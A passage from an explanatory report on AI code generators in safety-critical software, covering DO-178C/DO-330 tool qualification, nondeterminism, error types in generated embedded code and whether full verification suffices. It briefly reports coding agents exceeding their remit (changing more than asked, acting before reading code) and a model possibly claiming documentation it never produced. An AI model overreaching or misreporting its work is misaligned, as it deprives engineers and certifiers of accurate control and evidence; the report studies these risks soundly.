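DO-330 classes parts like the faulty search as external components. A tool's design must identify these components, which include file management routines and memory allocation calls, and at TQL-1 the developer's tests must exercise each function the tool uses from them. Pothon explains that the committee added these rules to replace an older concern with the tool's object code. For a hosted model, the equivalent list would include the chip vendor's compiler and numerical routines on every platform that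 might handle a request. Anthropic, for example, serves its models on three families of chip.

### Changes around the model

Even if the model stays the same, its output can change because its input changes. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for the brake function on Monday, and the search component retrieves a header file in which torque is an integer in tenths of a newton-metre. On Tuesday a colleague adds an interface that uses floating-point newton-metres. The same request now retrieves the newer file, and the agent writes different code. Both versions may be right for the files the model received, but a team that logged only the engineer's request can't explain the difference.

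A vendor can also change an agent's output by revising the standing instructions sent with every request, often as part of an ordinary software update. Agents add further variation because the results of each round become input to the next. If the test program prints a timestamp or lists failures in a different order, the model's next input differs, and the agent may edit a different file. Batch-invariant software and a temperature of zero don't prevent any of this, since they guarantee the same output only for the same input.

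### The determinism rule in aviation

DO-178B, the aviation guidance in use from 1992, allowed projects to qualify only deterministic tools. Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, a study that the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy, report that it defined a deterministic tool as one that always gives identical output for identical input data in an unchanged environment. Taken literally, this excludes a model that samples at random. It also excludes a temperature-zero model on a shared server, where other users' requests can affect the output, unless those requests count as part of the environment. A local model with batch-invariant software meets the definition. Kornecki and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't concern how a tool produces its output, so a neural network can meet it even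 though nobody can explain its weights.

The FAA later loosened the rule in its Order 8110.49. It said the literal reading was often too restrictive and accepted a tool as deterministic if an applicant could show that every possible variation of the output for a given input was correct. Its example was a diagram editor that stores its data in tables. The user can't control the order of the rows, but the order doesn't affect the meaning. Tools that affect the final executable image still had to meet the literal definition.

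An AI code generator probably falls under that exception, since its source code becomes the executable, though the FAA may have had mainly compilers and linkers in mind. Even the wider reading wouldn't help it much, because nobody can list the functions a model might write for one requirement, as they could list the limited number of harmless row orders in a table. A team could check each function as the tool writes it, but then it wouldn't need to qualify the tool. The wider reading could apply to an AI reviewer, since the reviewer doesn't affect the executable. The reviewer would fail that reading whenever one run reported the reversed comparison in the brake function and the next reported nothing, because those results can't both be correct.

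Tool vendors found the rule hard to satisfy even for conventional programs. One told Kornecki and colleagues that its generator sorted a diagram's blocks by name before writing code, and that it had tested this only implicitly, through more than 6,000 past models. Another relied on regression tests and on the simplicity of its output, a sequence of calls to library functions that it had verified rigorously. Most applicants admitted they did not usually raise the subject. Kornecki and colleagues concluded that the requirement did not seem realistically testable, and suggested that "predictability", which a team could measure, might serve better. Someone would then have to decide how much predictability is enough. For AI tools that would mean setting an acceptable error rate, which no aviation rule for tools does.

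Order 8110.49 interprets the tool guidance in DO-178B, which has since been revised. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), the committee rewrote section 12.2, which had contained the determinism rule, and moved the guidance on how to qualify a tool into DO-330.

DO-330 emphasizes whether the tool has stayed the same, and even at TQL-5 the user has to identify and archive its configuration. A model that samples at high temperature on an archived machine can meet those conditions, but a model behind a vendor's service can't, even at temperature zero, because the user has nothing to archive.

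Industry engineers still raise the older objection about nondeterminism. In *AI-Based Tooling*, slides from the embedded-software company Wind River for a workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, Charrier (2026) describes AI results as probabilistic and a poor fit for the "determinism/predictability" of qualification. He wants a human in the loop until the standard is updated.

### Does repeatable output make a tool safer?

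A deterministic model can make the same error on every run, such as generating a limiter that returns the higher of the requested and maximum torque instead of the lower. A test that requests more than the maximum torque catches this error whether the model makes it always or occasionally. Differences in wording between correct limiters do no harm. If a project verifies each function independently, variation in the generator's output adds some review work but doesn't reduce safety.

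Random sampling doesn't invalidate the validation statistics either, because the fault rate *p* that the trials estimate already includes variation between runs. If a prompt produces a faulty function in one run out of 50, a single trial of that prompt will miss the fault 98% of the time, but thousands of trials on different prompts still estimate the average risk correctly. The estimate stops being valid when the tool changes between the trials and the project, because *p* then describes the old version. Silent updates are therefore a more serious obstacle to qualification than randomness.

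Determinism helps most after something goes wrong, because an engineer can reproduce the fault, report it, and later confirm that the repair worked. DO-330's analysis of known tool problems depends on such reports. Anthropic's engineers struggled to find a bug that disappeared when they turned on debugging tools, and a customer without access to the servers would have had no chance of finding it.

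Generating the function five times with one model and accepting it if all five versions behave alike makes a weaker case than the nearest precedent, which is using two separately developed tools for the same job. The five runs share the same training, so if the model has learned to misread a phrase in the requirement, all five versions can produce the same wrong torque. Even for two separate tools, Pothon notes in *Dissimilar tools* that DO-330 gives the approach as an example of an alternative method but doesn't define its effect on qualification, and that certification authorities may answer the question differently.

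### Which variation can a team remove?

Each of the usual measures deals with only some of the variation.

| Measure | Random sampling | Batching | Provider changes | Changes in agent, instructions or retrieved files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | Removes it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dated model version on a vendor's service | No effect | No effect | Fixes the weights but not the serving software | No effect |
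| Local open-weight model with batch-invariant software | Removes it at temperature zero or with a fixed seed | Removes it | Removes them | No effect |
| Archived copy of the agent, its instructions and the project files | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes them |

A team that uses a dated version relies on the vendor's promise, and Anthropic's faults show that this promise covers little of the tool. The team can watch for changes by sending the same prompts every day and comparing the answers. If it sends 100 prompts a day and a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the fault has about a 55% chance each day of affecting at least one of them. The affected answer might still look normal, as many did in Anthropic's own evaluations.

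A local copy gives much firmer control. The team computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does, and compares it before each use. The hashes have to cover the weights, the program that runs them, the numerical library and the settings, and the team also has to record the GPU model and driver. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B at AUMOVIO shows that a car supplier can run a local model on its own code. The team still needs the trials, because matching hashes show only that the files are the ones it tested, not that the model writes good brake functions.

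Deterministic software greatly reduces the work of rechecking a tool when aging hardware is replaced. Suppose the team has to replace its GPUs after 30,000 clean trials. It can rerun the stored prompts on the new machine and compare the outputs automatically. Where the text matches, the earlier verdict on that function still holds. If 400 outputs differ, engineers review 400 functions instead of 30,000. Without determinism, nearly every output might differ in some trivial way, and the comparison would save no work.

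The team should log each round's output and the complete input the model received, including standing instructions and retrieved files, together with the settings and the date. The log can't bring back a model the vendor has withdrawn. But if a vendor announces that a fault affected its service from 25 to 28 August, the team can use the log to list every function the agent wrote on those days and review them again.

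The simplest protection is to treat the prompt as a working note and the generated code as the controlled item, which the team identifies, reviews, tests and archives. DO-178C requires projects to archive enough to regenerate, retest or modify the software later. A team using a qualified autocode generator may keep the diagram as its source and regenerate the code for each build, so it has to preserve the generator as well. A team that did this with an AI code generator might ship code that differs from the code it tested. If it stores the generated code instead, it needs only the compiler to rebuild the product, even if the model is no longer available.

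Code from an unqualified generator goes through the same reviews and tests as handwritten code, and so does every regenerated version. Pothon adds that the committee still wanted projects to use unqualified generators in the way their plans describe. He writes that recording a generator's options can matter when other tools verify its output, though it may seem useless when people do.

### Models that retire before the product does

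An airliner can stay in service for decades, and its software needs corrections throughout that time. Commercial models are replaced much faster. In its account of those few weeks in 2025, Anthropic names five versions that customers were using at once: Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

Suppose a manufacturer maintains a product for 30 years and the model's vendor withdraws each version after two years. The manufacturer would need 15 versions. If qualifying each one meant checking 30,000 functions, which takes roughly 17 person-years, the total would be about 255 person-years. Few projects would generate enough code during maintenance for the tool to save the labour that even one round takes.

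Conventional tools also change, but their users can usually limit the repeat work. If a compiler's release note lists a fix to macro handling, the impact analysis that DO-330 requires can focus on macros and leave most of the earlier evidence in place. A new model may differ in every weight. Nobody can identify the part that handles torque limits and show that it stayed the same, so someone has to rerun the trials.

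A manufacturer could instead keep its original local model for the whole 30 years. The evidence would stay valid as long as the hardware, or a replacement that gives matching outputs, kept working. But the manufacturer would be maintaining code with a model that fell behind newer ones early in the product's life, and it would have to keep people who know how to run that model.

Projects that verify all generated code avoid requalification, because they never qualified the tool, and can switch models with little extra work. Car makers still have to revisit the tool's error detection rating with each change of model. A TCL1 rating rests on the claim that later checks will catch the tool's errors, and the team based that claim on the old model's errors. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be of a kind that static analysis and existing tests don't detect.

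## What mistakes do AI code generators make in safety-critical code?

A project that doesn't qualify its AI code generator relies on later checks to catch the generator's errors, so the team has to know which errors to expect. For example, static analysis won't find a torque limiter that returns the higher of two values instead of the lower, and a test on a desktop computer won't find one that responds too late on the car's processor.

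Studies of generated embedded code point to five kinds of error, which the brake function can illustrate.

| Kind of error | Example in the brake function | Check that usually catches it | Check that can let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken coding rule | The code silently converts a signed torque value to an unsigned one | Static analyser | Tests that use only positive values |
| Wrong behaviour | It returns the higher torque | Tests written from the requirement | Compiler, static analyser |
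| Misread or invented requirement | It waits for three invalid readings before returning the safe value | Review against the requirement, or tests by someone who hasn't seen the code | Tests that the same model wrote |
| Timing or resource fault | It keeps using a torque limit that is a second old | Tests on the target hardware, execution-time analysis | Tests of the function on its own |
| Code that no requirement asked for | It contains a special case for a diagnostic mode | Tracing code to requirements, coverage analysis | Tests that check only the required behaviour |

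### Broken coding rules

Violations of the MISRA rules are the easiest errors to count because a static analyser can detect most of them. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, prompted five free chatbots once each for C++ code that implements popular checksum algorithms, which many safety-critical systems use to detect corrupted data. The prompt demanded full compliance with MISRA C++. The analyser PC-lint Plus found 13 violations in DeepSeek's program, 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's, though none of the programs was longer than 69 lines. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and the others Umer tested, so these counts are out of date.

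The violation counts are a poor measure of quality. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but didn't compile. In ChatGPT's program, 12 of the 18 violations came from one line of test data, and only one violation of a "Required" rule was in the checksum code. ChatGPT corrected that violation when Umer quoted the rule in a new prompt.

The October 2026 study by Zinovyeva and colleagues is closer to practice because it used AUMOVIO's production code. Qwen3-32B, prompted with the rules and the requirement, broke an average of 1.22 coding patterns per C function, compared with 2.45 in the engineers' code. The engineers did better on C++, with 0.84 compared with 1.25 to 2.88 for the models.

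The C result arises because the models tend to add a check for a null pointer (one that refers to no data) to every function. Engineers often omit this check because the calling function already guarantees a valid pointer, but a pattern checker that analyzes one function at a time counts the omission as a violation. The C++ rules gave less weight to such local checks and more to the company's own conventions. Of the nine developers in AUMOVIO's pilot, one said the assistant's output always conformed to the rules, five said most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never.

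*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) notes that static analysis tools can check only a subset of the MISRA C rules, so establishing full compliance also requires other methods, such as review.

Sending the analyser's warnings back to the model can also do harm. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares seven ways of doing this with three models. Two Qwen2.5 models removed the flagged pattern but often broke the program when the repair required restructuring. Models also tended to follow a warning when the task required the flagged behaviour, even if the prompt told them to put the specification first. The study covers security flaws, not safety, but a team runs the same risk if it lets an agent edit brake code until the analyser reports no warnings. The team should rerun the functional tests after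 every such repair.

### Wrong behaviour

Code can follow every coding rule and still do the wrong thing, and results from the automotive pipelines suggest that getting the behaviour right is harder than following the rules. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, had a small local model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write an adaptive cruise control in C++. Each version had to pass a structure check, the compiler, a static analyser with MISRA rules and a set of unit tests, which test a function in isolation. The pipeline reported failures to the model but withheld the details of failed tests so that the model couldn't tailor the code to them. Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts, of which eight were spent on the unit tests and 4.3 on the static analyser.

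In simulation, all three finished functions then followed a car at roughly 10 metres, the normal distance the team had set. Whether that is safe depends on speed, since a car at 108 km/h covers 10 metres in a third of a second. The team also required a minimum gap that grows with speed, so a controller could pass a test in slow traffic but fail one at motorway speed. Three runs of one well-known function, with a model that is now old, can't show how often the tests would miss such an error.

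Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), researchers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, chose a less familiar function, which swerves to avoid a collision when braking can't prevent one. In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, they asked GPT-4 for the function 20 times and, after each attempt, sent back a report of the simulated tests and asked for a correction. In three of the seven tests, another car cuts in and brakes with a gap of 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than a skilled driver's reaction time. Two more add a vehicle that blocks the escape lane, and the last two check that the car doesn't change lanes without cause.

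Of the 40 versions, the 26th was the first to pass all seven tests. Six of the 20 corrections made the code worse, because the new version failed to run or crashed in some scenarios. Only five of the other 14 passed more tests than the version they replaced. The team also tried five open models, and none produced a working version. These results are also dated, and the code was Python for checking a function's description early in development, not code for a vehicle.

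Newer models do much better on small control tasks. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five controllers, such as one that fills a tank and one that keeps a pressure vessel safe while its door is open. The agents worked from written descriptions to write firmware for a simulated microcontroller, tested it themselves and submitted it once to an evaluator whose tests they couldn't see. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs. The best local model, Qwen3.5-27B, passed nine, GPT-5.4-mini passed eight, and the smallest model passed none.

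GPT-5.4's 93% result has a 95% interval of 70% to 99%. This interval understates the uncertainty, because the 15 runs cover only five tasks, each repeated three times.

The same experiment shows why a generator's own tests are weak evidence. An agent could test the levels at which the tank's pump switches on and off, see every test pass, and never check that the pump holds its last safe setting between them. GPT-5.4-mini did no better when it could build and test its code (eight passes) than when it had to submit without doing so (ten), though the samples are too small to say that testing hurt. Giving one local model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, detailed results from the hidden tests raised its passes from four to ten, so it could often repair errors that its own tests had missed.

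Even independent tests miss errors in behavior they don't exercise. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), a study of changes to open-source projects, reports that some generated code passed every test without implementing the required fix or feature. In these cases, the original change had added no test for the fix or feature, and two doctoral students found the omissions by reading the code. A requirement without a test would leave the same gap in a safety-critical project.

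### Misread and invented requirements

The most detailed sorting of such errors comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RealEmbedBench*, who built 5,142 tasks from open-source embedded software and ran six models on them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eighty of the tasks concern state machines, programs that move between named conditions such as "connecting" and "disconnected" when events occur. Braking and flight control software often has this form. The team examined 50 faulty answers:

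- 38% called a function or interface that the project doesn't have;
- 32% evaluated a condition at the wrong point;
- 22% merged separate transitions into one;
- 14% added states or layers that the design didn't contain.

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have had more than one fault. With only 50 cases, the first figure could plausibly be between about 25% and 52%, so the order of the top two is unreliable.

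An invented function is the least dangerous of these mistakes, because the compiler or linker normally rejects a call to something that doesn't exist. A misplaced condition is much harder to find. In one example, a device had to move to its disconnected state when a connection timer expired. The same event also had to trigger a factory reset if this was the device's first connection, or log a warning if it wasn't. The generated code contained every state and action in the requirement, but it moved to the disconnected state before checking whether the connection was the first. A static analyser would have nothing to flag, and a test would catch the mistake only if it checked the order of events as well as the device's final state.

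Models also misread requirements when they lack the surrounding code. When Huang and colleagues removed all project context, GPT-5.2's score for generated functions fell from 0.51 to 0.25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.71 to 0.41. The code just before and after the missing function mattered most. All 11 experts Nouri and colleagues interviewed from two car makers agreed that models also misunderstand specialist terms. Some gave examples from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction.

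Huang and colleagues scored generated functions by their similarity to the original code, on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct function written in another style can score lower than a wrong one that closely copies the original, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of the functions were correct. The requirements were also tidier than real ones, because a language model wrote them from the finished code and reviewers corrected them. Requirements that engineers write before any code exists would probably be easier to misread.

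### Timing and resource faults

In the experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the weaker models did worst on timing. The hardest task was a filter tank whose controller had to detect three clear water samples, wait at least 400 milliseconds before opening the drain, and start again if the water turned cloudy in the meantime. Only GPT-5.4 passed it in the main test condition, in two of three runs. GPT-5.4-mini's controller for a heated mixing tank consistently passed the hidden tests of its logic but failed when the evaluator connected it to the simulated tank, a failure that tests of single functions would have missed.

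In *EmbedGym* (2026), a simulated test bench for microcontroller programs, an agent that had only the compiler's output built its program without errors and submitted it immediately, although the code was faulty. The fault showed up only when an agent could change the simulated sensor's reading and watch the response.

Timing errors also appeared when Huang and colleagues had models translate functions from one embedded operating system to another. They ran the translations against about three tests per function, which measures behaviour more directly than the similarity scores do. The five general-purpose models passed between 70% and 78%. Of 300 failures, 7.8% involved a wrong return value. In one example, the code read a message queue and failed to report a timeout in the form the new system expected, so the caller could miss that its data had not arrived. A test would have to let the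 queue time out to reveal this error. The 17% pass rate for the study's hardest direction, from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread, comes from a single function, so it doesn't show how well models handle that translation in general.

Resource use is less well measured. The extra null checks that Zinovyeva and colleagues found in generated C take up memory, and each added branch makes it harder to analyze worst-case execution time, the longest a function can take on its processor. They didn't measure either effect or check whether the functions compiled. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran everything in simulation, with sensor readings as text messages, and say that only real hardware can fully expose effects such as sensor jitter and communication delays. To find these faults, a team would need to test on the target processor and analyze execution time.

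### Code that no requirement asked for

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark with 11 measures of overreach by coding agents, finds that agents often change more than the user asked and act before reading the code their changes depend on, with no visible sign of trouble. New permission rules and tools cut these violations by at most 52%. The benchmark covers general software, so its rates may not hold for a brake controller in a tightly restricted project.

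Ordinary tests tend to miss unrequested features because engineers write tests only for what was requested. Coverage analysis catches some of these additions. If a brake function contains an unrequested branch for a diagnostic mode, tests written from the requirements never enter it, and the coverage report shows a gap. An engineer must then remove the branch or justify it. Models often add null checks, which would create many such gaps because requirements-based tests rarely pass an invalid pointer.

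Test coverage doesn't reveal unrequested code that runs every time. If the agent adds a line that logs each torque value, every test executes it and the report counts it as covered, so someone has to check which requirement the line serves. Dead code, meaning operations that have no effect on the result, is easier to find. Umer's analyser reported three cases of it in Meta AI's checksum program.

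### How these errors differ from those of people and conventional tools

Engineers also make every kind of error described here. The experts Nouri and colleagues interviewed said that human code has similar problems and suggested the same reviews and tests for both. It is still unknown whether AI code generators make more or fewer of these errors than engineers. Of these studies, only Zinovyeva and colleagues' compared generated code with code that engineers had shipped, and it counted pattern violations rather than faults.

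A conventional autocode generator repeats its mistakes, which makes them easier to find than an AI code generator's. Suppose a conventional generator has a wrong rule for invalid signals, and 40 functions in the car handle invalid signals. All 40 contain the same fault, so one failed test leads an engineer to the rule, and a search for that rule finds the other 39. Now suppose an AI code generator writes the 40 functions and gets 38 right. One of the other two might reverse the validity check, and the other might check validity only after using the signal. An engineer who finds the first fault still doesn't know where the second one is, or that it exists. Unless it has a machine-checked proof, the team has to test each function without relying on results from the others.

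The two faulty functions would also look much like the 38 good ones. In one translation that Huang and colleagues describe, the original code protected shared data with a lock and a signalling mechanism, and the model replaced both with a semaphore, another common tool for coordinating tasks. The semaphore call is normal on the target system, but it doesn't do the same job.

Some mistakes still follow a pattern. Signed-to-unsigned conversions made up 44 of the 155 violations that Umer counted in the five chatbots' programs, and about a third of the faulty state machines had misplaced conditions. A team can aim extra tests at patterns like these, for example by checking the order of events in every state machine. The published proportions are too rough to base a test plan on, since they come from a few hundred failures in open-source projects and short exercises, none of them developed under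 DO-178C or to ASIL D. A supplier would get better figures by logging every fault that its reviews and tests find in generated code, along with the check that found it and the earlier checks that missed it.

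## Is it enough to verify everything the AI writes?

Many engineers would answer that a team needn't qualify an AI code generator if it checks everything the generator writes. For aircraft, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI code generator automates part of a required process, coding, so the project must qualify it unless somebody verifies its output.
2. The team puts every generated function through all the reviews, analyses and tests that DO-178C requires of hand-written code.
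3. The team has therefore verified the output and taken no credit for the tool, so it has nothing to qualify.

Car makers can reach the same result through a TCL1 rating. The argument is weaker under the current edition of IEC 61508, where a code generator stays in class T3 no matter what checks follow.

The argument that verifying the output is enough is attractive because qualifying a tool takes a lot of work. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, qualification at TQL-1 to TQL-4 takes roughly as much work as certifying software at levels A to D.

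The strongest version of the argument that verification is enough treats the AI like a new engineer whose work is always checked. DO-178C doesn't exempt a senior engineer's level A code from review, and certification authorities don't qualify engineers as tools. Camacho and Krilenko (2026), in *Tool integration provides AI with the guardrails needed for embedded code generation*, write for the test-tool vendor Parasoft that unit tests and review already deal with incorrect AI code, much as they do with code from less experienced developers. A practitioner's blog post, *DO-178C Traceability*, goes further and gives AI output no authority until a human has reviewed it and a script has checked its structure.

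Checks that apply to any code, whoever wrote it, can also reject generated code. The toolchain in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* applies the same proofs and MISRA checks to any C module. For one module, the reference version passed functional verification, but the versions written by language models did not. A team that skips such checks can't argue that verifying the output is enough. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, say that accepting generated code with minimal review offers "no path to certification" for safety-critical systems.

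### Full verification at level A

EASA expects an applicant using DO-178C to satisfy all the objectives for the software level and produce all the associated records. For the level A function that limits how far the elevator may move, this involves five kinds of work.

Reviewers first check that the software's high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and are accurate, consistent and verifiable. They then compare the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from, with the high-level ones.

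Next, a reviewer compares the source code with the low-level requirements, the software architecture and the coding standard. DO-178C requires independence for some objectives, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. For generated code, the safest reading is that the engineer who wrote the prompt and accepted the output counts as the author, so a colleague has to review it.

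Testers then derive tests from the requirements, covering both normal and abnormal inputs. For the elevator function, they would test a requested movement beyond the limit and an invalid airspeed. Some tests must show that the program is compatible with the actual flight computer.

Structural coverage analysis follows, and level A requires MC/DC. Suppose the function clips a command when the airspeed signal is valid and the command exceeds the limit. Three tests are enough for that decision: one where both conditions hold, one where only the signal is valid, and one where only the command exceeds the limit. The team also has to verify any object code added by the compiler that nobody can trace to the source.

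Finally, engineers trace each requirement to the code and tests that address it, and each piece of code back to a requirement.

The number of objectives grows with the software level. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, counts slightly more objectives that need independence than another widely published tally does:

| Software level | Objectives | Needing independence, common tally | Needing independence, Rapita Systems |
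|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 18 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both tallies rise by 13 from level C to level B, which agrees with the independence requirements that Holloway and Graydon (2018) list as new at level B. Their NASA study for the FAA, *Explicate ’78*, reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C.

### How much does the AI then save?

Only one of the 71 level A objectives is to develop the source code, while 43 concern verification. If the team keeps all the verification, the AI saves only part of the coding effort. Let *c* be coding's share of the project's cost, *s* the fraction of coding effort the AI saves, *v* verification's share of the cost, and *x* the fraction by which verification grows because of the generated code. The net saving is

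c × s − v × x

If coding accounts for 15% of a project's cost and AI removes two thirds of that, the project saves 10% of its total cost. If verification accounts for half the cost, a 20% increase in verification work cancels the saving. These shares are assumptions and vary between projects, but the calculation shows why a tool that makes coding much faster may hardly change the budget.

AI code generators could increase verification work by producing more code to check or code that needs more corrections. Camacho and Krilenko report that over 70% of developers rewrite or restructure AI-generated code before production use, and they regard the volume of code as a bigger problem than its errors. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* likewise warns that assistants can generate safety-critical code faster than teams can produce the evidence to justify it. Jama Software and Camacho and Krilenko's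 company both sell products for managing that evidence. A generator that made fewer mistakes than an engineer could instead reduce verification work, because reviewers would send back fewer functions.

### Passing the checks may not be enough

The no-credit argument assumes that the checks provide all the confidence in the finished code. They can't do this for level A software, because testing would have to run far longer than the 340 years in the SIL 1 example.

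Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), make the calculation for a system that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

One copy of the system would have to run for 1,141,550 years before testers could expect to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure gives a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

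Finding and fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program's failure rates as its programmers removed bugs one by one. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, its top level, yet acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

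In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C, the main argument is that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies them. A separate confidence argument rests on planning, configuration management, quality assurance, contact with the certification authority, and checks on the verification itself. All the differences between level B and level A are in this confidence argument. DO-178C gives no reason for most of its objectives, so readers can't tell from the text how much it relies on a competent person having written the code.

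Supporters of the no-credit argument can reply that the team still follows a process when an AI writes the code. It still writes plans, controls versions and audits its own work. None of the objectives concerns the programmer's thinking, so a careless engineer's code needs the same evidence for approval as a careful one's.

Verifying everything the AI writes is enough only if its code reaches the checks with about as many faults as engineers' code and the checks catch those faults about as often. Suppose engineers write 5,000 functions, 2% of them are faulty when they reach the checks, and the checks catch 99% of the faulty ones. One faulty function remains. If an AI writes the functions and 6% are faulty, three remain. Three also remain if only 2% of the AI's functions are faulty but the checks catch 97% of those.

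A team can partly measure how often its generator produces faulty code. In samples of 500 functions, fault rates of 2% and 6% would show up as roughly 10 and 30 faulty functions, though nobody can observe a failure rate of one in a billion. If the team's fault log separates generated from hand-written code, the team can stop using the generator for the kinds of function where it produces more faults than people do. The log can't count faults that every check missed.

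### Code without its design reasoning

An engineer who writes the elevator function by hand makes design decisions and can explain them to a reviewer. Suppose the requirement doesn't specify what to do when the airspeed signal drops out. The engineer may decide to use the last valid airspeed for 40 milliseconds and then switch to the tightest limit. A model may write the same code, but if a reviewer asks why, it generates a new explanation that may be unrelated to how it produced the code.

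Losing the reasoning affects safety as well as convenience. DO-178C classes a decision like the 40-millisecond hold as a derived requirement, one that doesn't come directly from the higher-level requirements, and the team must pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system. Holloway and Graydon explain that showing software to be correct shows it to be safe only because these assessors have separately examined the full set of requirements. If the model makes the decision and nobody recognises it as a decision, the assessors never hear about it. They might have objected that the airspeed can change too much in 40 milliseconds during a steep dive.

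The usual remedy is to settle such questions before any code exists. Engineers write and review low-level requirements that cover the lost signal, the model only translates them into code, and the reviewer rejects any behaviour the requirements don't mention. This keeps the reasoning in the requirements, as DO-178C already calls for.

Working from low-level requirements also reduces what the AI contributes. A requirement such as "return the lower of the commanded angle and the limit" is nearly the code itself. A team that has the model work from high-level requirements saves more effort, but an engineer must then find, document and justify every design decision in the generated code. That can take longer than making the decisions.

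### Documents that only look complete

Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July post to a system safety mailing list, objected to the idea that language models would inevitably replace conventionally written code. He noted that IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, has more than 50 documentation requirements for code. He wrote that a model "might hallucinate that it has fulfilled them all", but that no human would take the claim seriously. His quick answer to whether code "developed" by a language model could satisfy IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262 was "no".

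Ladkin is right about a model that produces both the code and the paperwork. But in the no-credit argument, the project produces the evidence. Test logs come from test runs, and review records come from engineers who read the code. A model can draft a design description for an engineer to correct, but it can't create a genuine record of a review that never happened. Similarly, Parasoft allows AI-generated content only if it links to evidence that people can trace and rerun, and requires a qualified human to approve the final assurance argument.

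A fluent draft can still leave something out. According to Holloway and Graydon, DO-178C's evidence depends on project records being complete, but no objective specifically requires showing that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. If a model drafts 40 requirements and omits the one for a failed sensor, reviewers can find all 40 accurate and consistent without noticing the gap. To find it, they have to start from the system requirements and hazards and ask what is missing.

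Conventional scripts can check part of the paperwork. *DO-178C Traceability* uses them to calculate coverage percentages and requirement links, and backs them with more than 700 automated tests. But scripts like these only confirm that a requirement is linked to some code. Someone still has to read the code to see whether it does what the requirement specifies. If the team relies on the scripts' link reports without checking them, it may have to qualify the scripts, even though it has left the AI unqualified.

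### Requirements and tests from the same model

If the same model writes and checks the code, the check may repeat the error it should catch. Suppose the model misreads the requirement for 2% of the functions it writes and 2% of the tests. If the misreadings are unrelated, the function and its test will both be wrong in at most about 2 cases in 5,000. If the model misreads the same requirements the same way each time, wrong code will pass a wrong test in 100 of the 5,000.

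Programmers working separately also make the same errors. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two answers from one model have much more in common than programs written by two people.

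The no-credit argument still holds, but the need for independence limits where the team can use the AI. DO-178C requires an independent person for many level A checks, so a test written by the generating model earns no certification credit until an engineer has verified it. The simplest arrangement is to let the model write the code and have someone who hasn't seen that code write the tests. If the model also drafts the tests, that person has to work out each expected result from the requirement before looking at the model's answer, which takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

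Requirements need even more care. If a model drafts a wrong requirement, and people then write both code and tests from it, independent checks of the code will pass even though the program does the wrong thing. Only comparing the drafted requirements with the system requirements can expose the error.

### How credit creeps in

A team that starts by verifying everything the AI writes can end up taking credit for the AI's own tests without ever deciding to. Suppose a reviewer normally spends an hour on a function like the elevator limiter. The agent now attaches a note that it wrote 40 tests and all of them passed, so the reviewer assumes the function works and spends only 20 minutes on it. The project plan still describes an independent review and the reviewer still signs the record, but the AI's test result has replaced 40 minutes of checking.

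Under DO-178C, the project should now qualify the tool, probably at TQL-4, because the team used unverified test results to shorten a different activity, the code review. In a car project, the team would have to reconsider the claim that later checks will catch the tool's errors.

If an agent writes 1,000 lines a day and a reviewer can properly read 150 an hour, reviewing a day's code takes nearly seven hours. At 3,000 lines a day, it takes 20 hours. The team can slow the agent down or add reviewers, but the easiest response is to read less of the code.

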